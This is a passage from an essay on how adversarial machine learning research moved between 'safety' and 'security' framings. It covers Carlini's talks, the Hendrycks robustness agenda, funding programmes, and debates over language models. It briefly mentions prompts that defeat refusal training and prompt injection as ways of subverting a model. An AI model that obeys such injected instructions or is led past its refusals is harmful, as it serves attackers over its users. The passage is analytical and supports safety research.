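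The best explanation for the survival of security vocabulary may be that researchers needed security's methods to get reliable results, and the methods came with their own terms. This explains better than the alternatives why some papers discuss attacks throughout without a plausible attacker. It is still partly an inference, because the guidelines record what researchers thought in 2019, and the terms were already common in 2016.

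The reason for a test should still affect its details. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam filter, whose attacker cannot see inside it, with a self-driving car's vision system, whose designers want to know the worst case. Testing the filter requires a realistic account of what spammers can learn and do, while testing the car requires the widest search for failures its designers can manage.

### Moving the boundary

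After 2019 some researchers again treated adversarial examples as a safety problem, while others argued for a stricter division between safety and security. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", or reducing hazards in how people deploy systems. Robustness covered both rare accidents and deliberate attacks.

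Hendrycks and colleagues described stop signs without stickers that were tilted, partly hidden, or held upside down by a traffic officer to show that drivers should ignore them. They suggested that training against the worst environments an adversary can create might also prepare a system for rare events that nobody planned. Like Gilmer's team, they warned against concentrating on small perturbations.

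Carlini also urged security researchers to be more practical. In a talk on attacks that matter, he said the field had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should turn to real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, with realistic threat models (Carlini, 2021). He valued a defence for what it taught researchers, whether or not it proved robust. He therefore helped to broaden the safety description in the same year that he argued for a stricter security one.

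Funding programmes also separated security from safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* contrasts DARPA's GARD programme with a 2023 programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded research on safe learning systems but excluded work on securing them against adversaries. A researcher with a method for making classifiers robust could have applied to DARPA by describing an attacker, but would have had to describe a different problem to the NSF. A 2021 ICLR workshop had both "security" and "safety" in its title and called for the two communities to work together.

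### A warning to alignment researchers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini later presented the field's history to alignment researchers, introducing himself as a computer security person. He showed them a picture of a cat that a network labelled "guacamole" with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the image. He said the mistake mattered because it showed how easily a model that works well on ordinary inputs can fail on others, not because anyone was going to turn cats into guacamole.

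He told them that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one small problem. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack had risen steadily until 2020 and then almost levelled off. The RobustBench figures are broadly consistent with this, since the record rose by only about eight points between 2020 and 2024. But this score measures only one kind of progress, and over the same ten years researchers also developed certified defences and much better ways of testing uncertified ones.

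Carlini then showed that even a defence presented at a leading security conference could still be poorly tested. One recent example had 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and its designers' attack raised that figure to about 100%, although an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

His argument for using an adversary was about safety. If an adversary cannot make a model deceive its users, he argued, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. This holds only if the adversary's search covers at least the situations the model will meet in use, and KataGo's repeated defeats show how hard it is to be sure of that. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

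An audience member asked whether language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text can be changed in fewer ways than an image can. Carlini thought they might be. However, he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he did not think anybody could do the same for a language model.

### Where the dispute stands

Language models have made it harder to separate safety from security. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which is usually called safety work, and people then look for prompts that defeat the training, which looks like a security attack. Some critics dismiss such attacks because the models' instructions for building a bomb, for example, are too naive to be dangerous. As *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* points out, a security researcher can reply that the refusal was supposed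 to hold and did not. The same disagreement had arisen over small perturbations, where breaking a defence showed that the claim being tested was false, even if no one would use the attack.

In a 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues distinguish security from safety by intent. They class adversarial examples as a security problem and mistakes in unfamiliar conditions as a safety problem, but acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report* of the same year uses "safety" more broadly, to include preventing malicious use.

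The meaning of "alignment" has been changing too. *Alignment and safety part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do "just" alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues asked that each paper on adversarial machine learning state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to improve scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. Gilmer's team had given much the same advice in 2018.

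Researchers who agree on definitions still disagree about how to classify the research. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that plan and act, adopts the definitions that Lin's team proposed. It groups robustness with safety, because the two share methods of protection, and groups security with privacy. It uses prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a system will read, as an example of an attack on robustness. Lin's team had used it as an example of a security breach.
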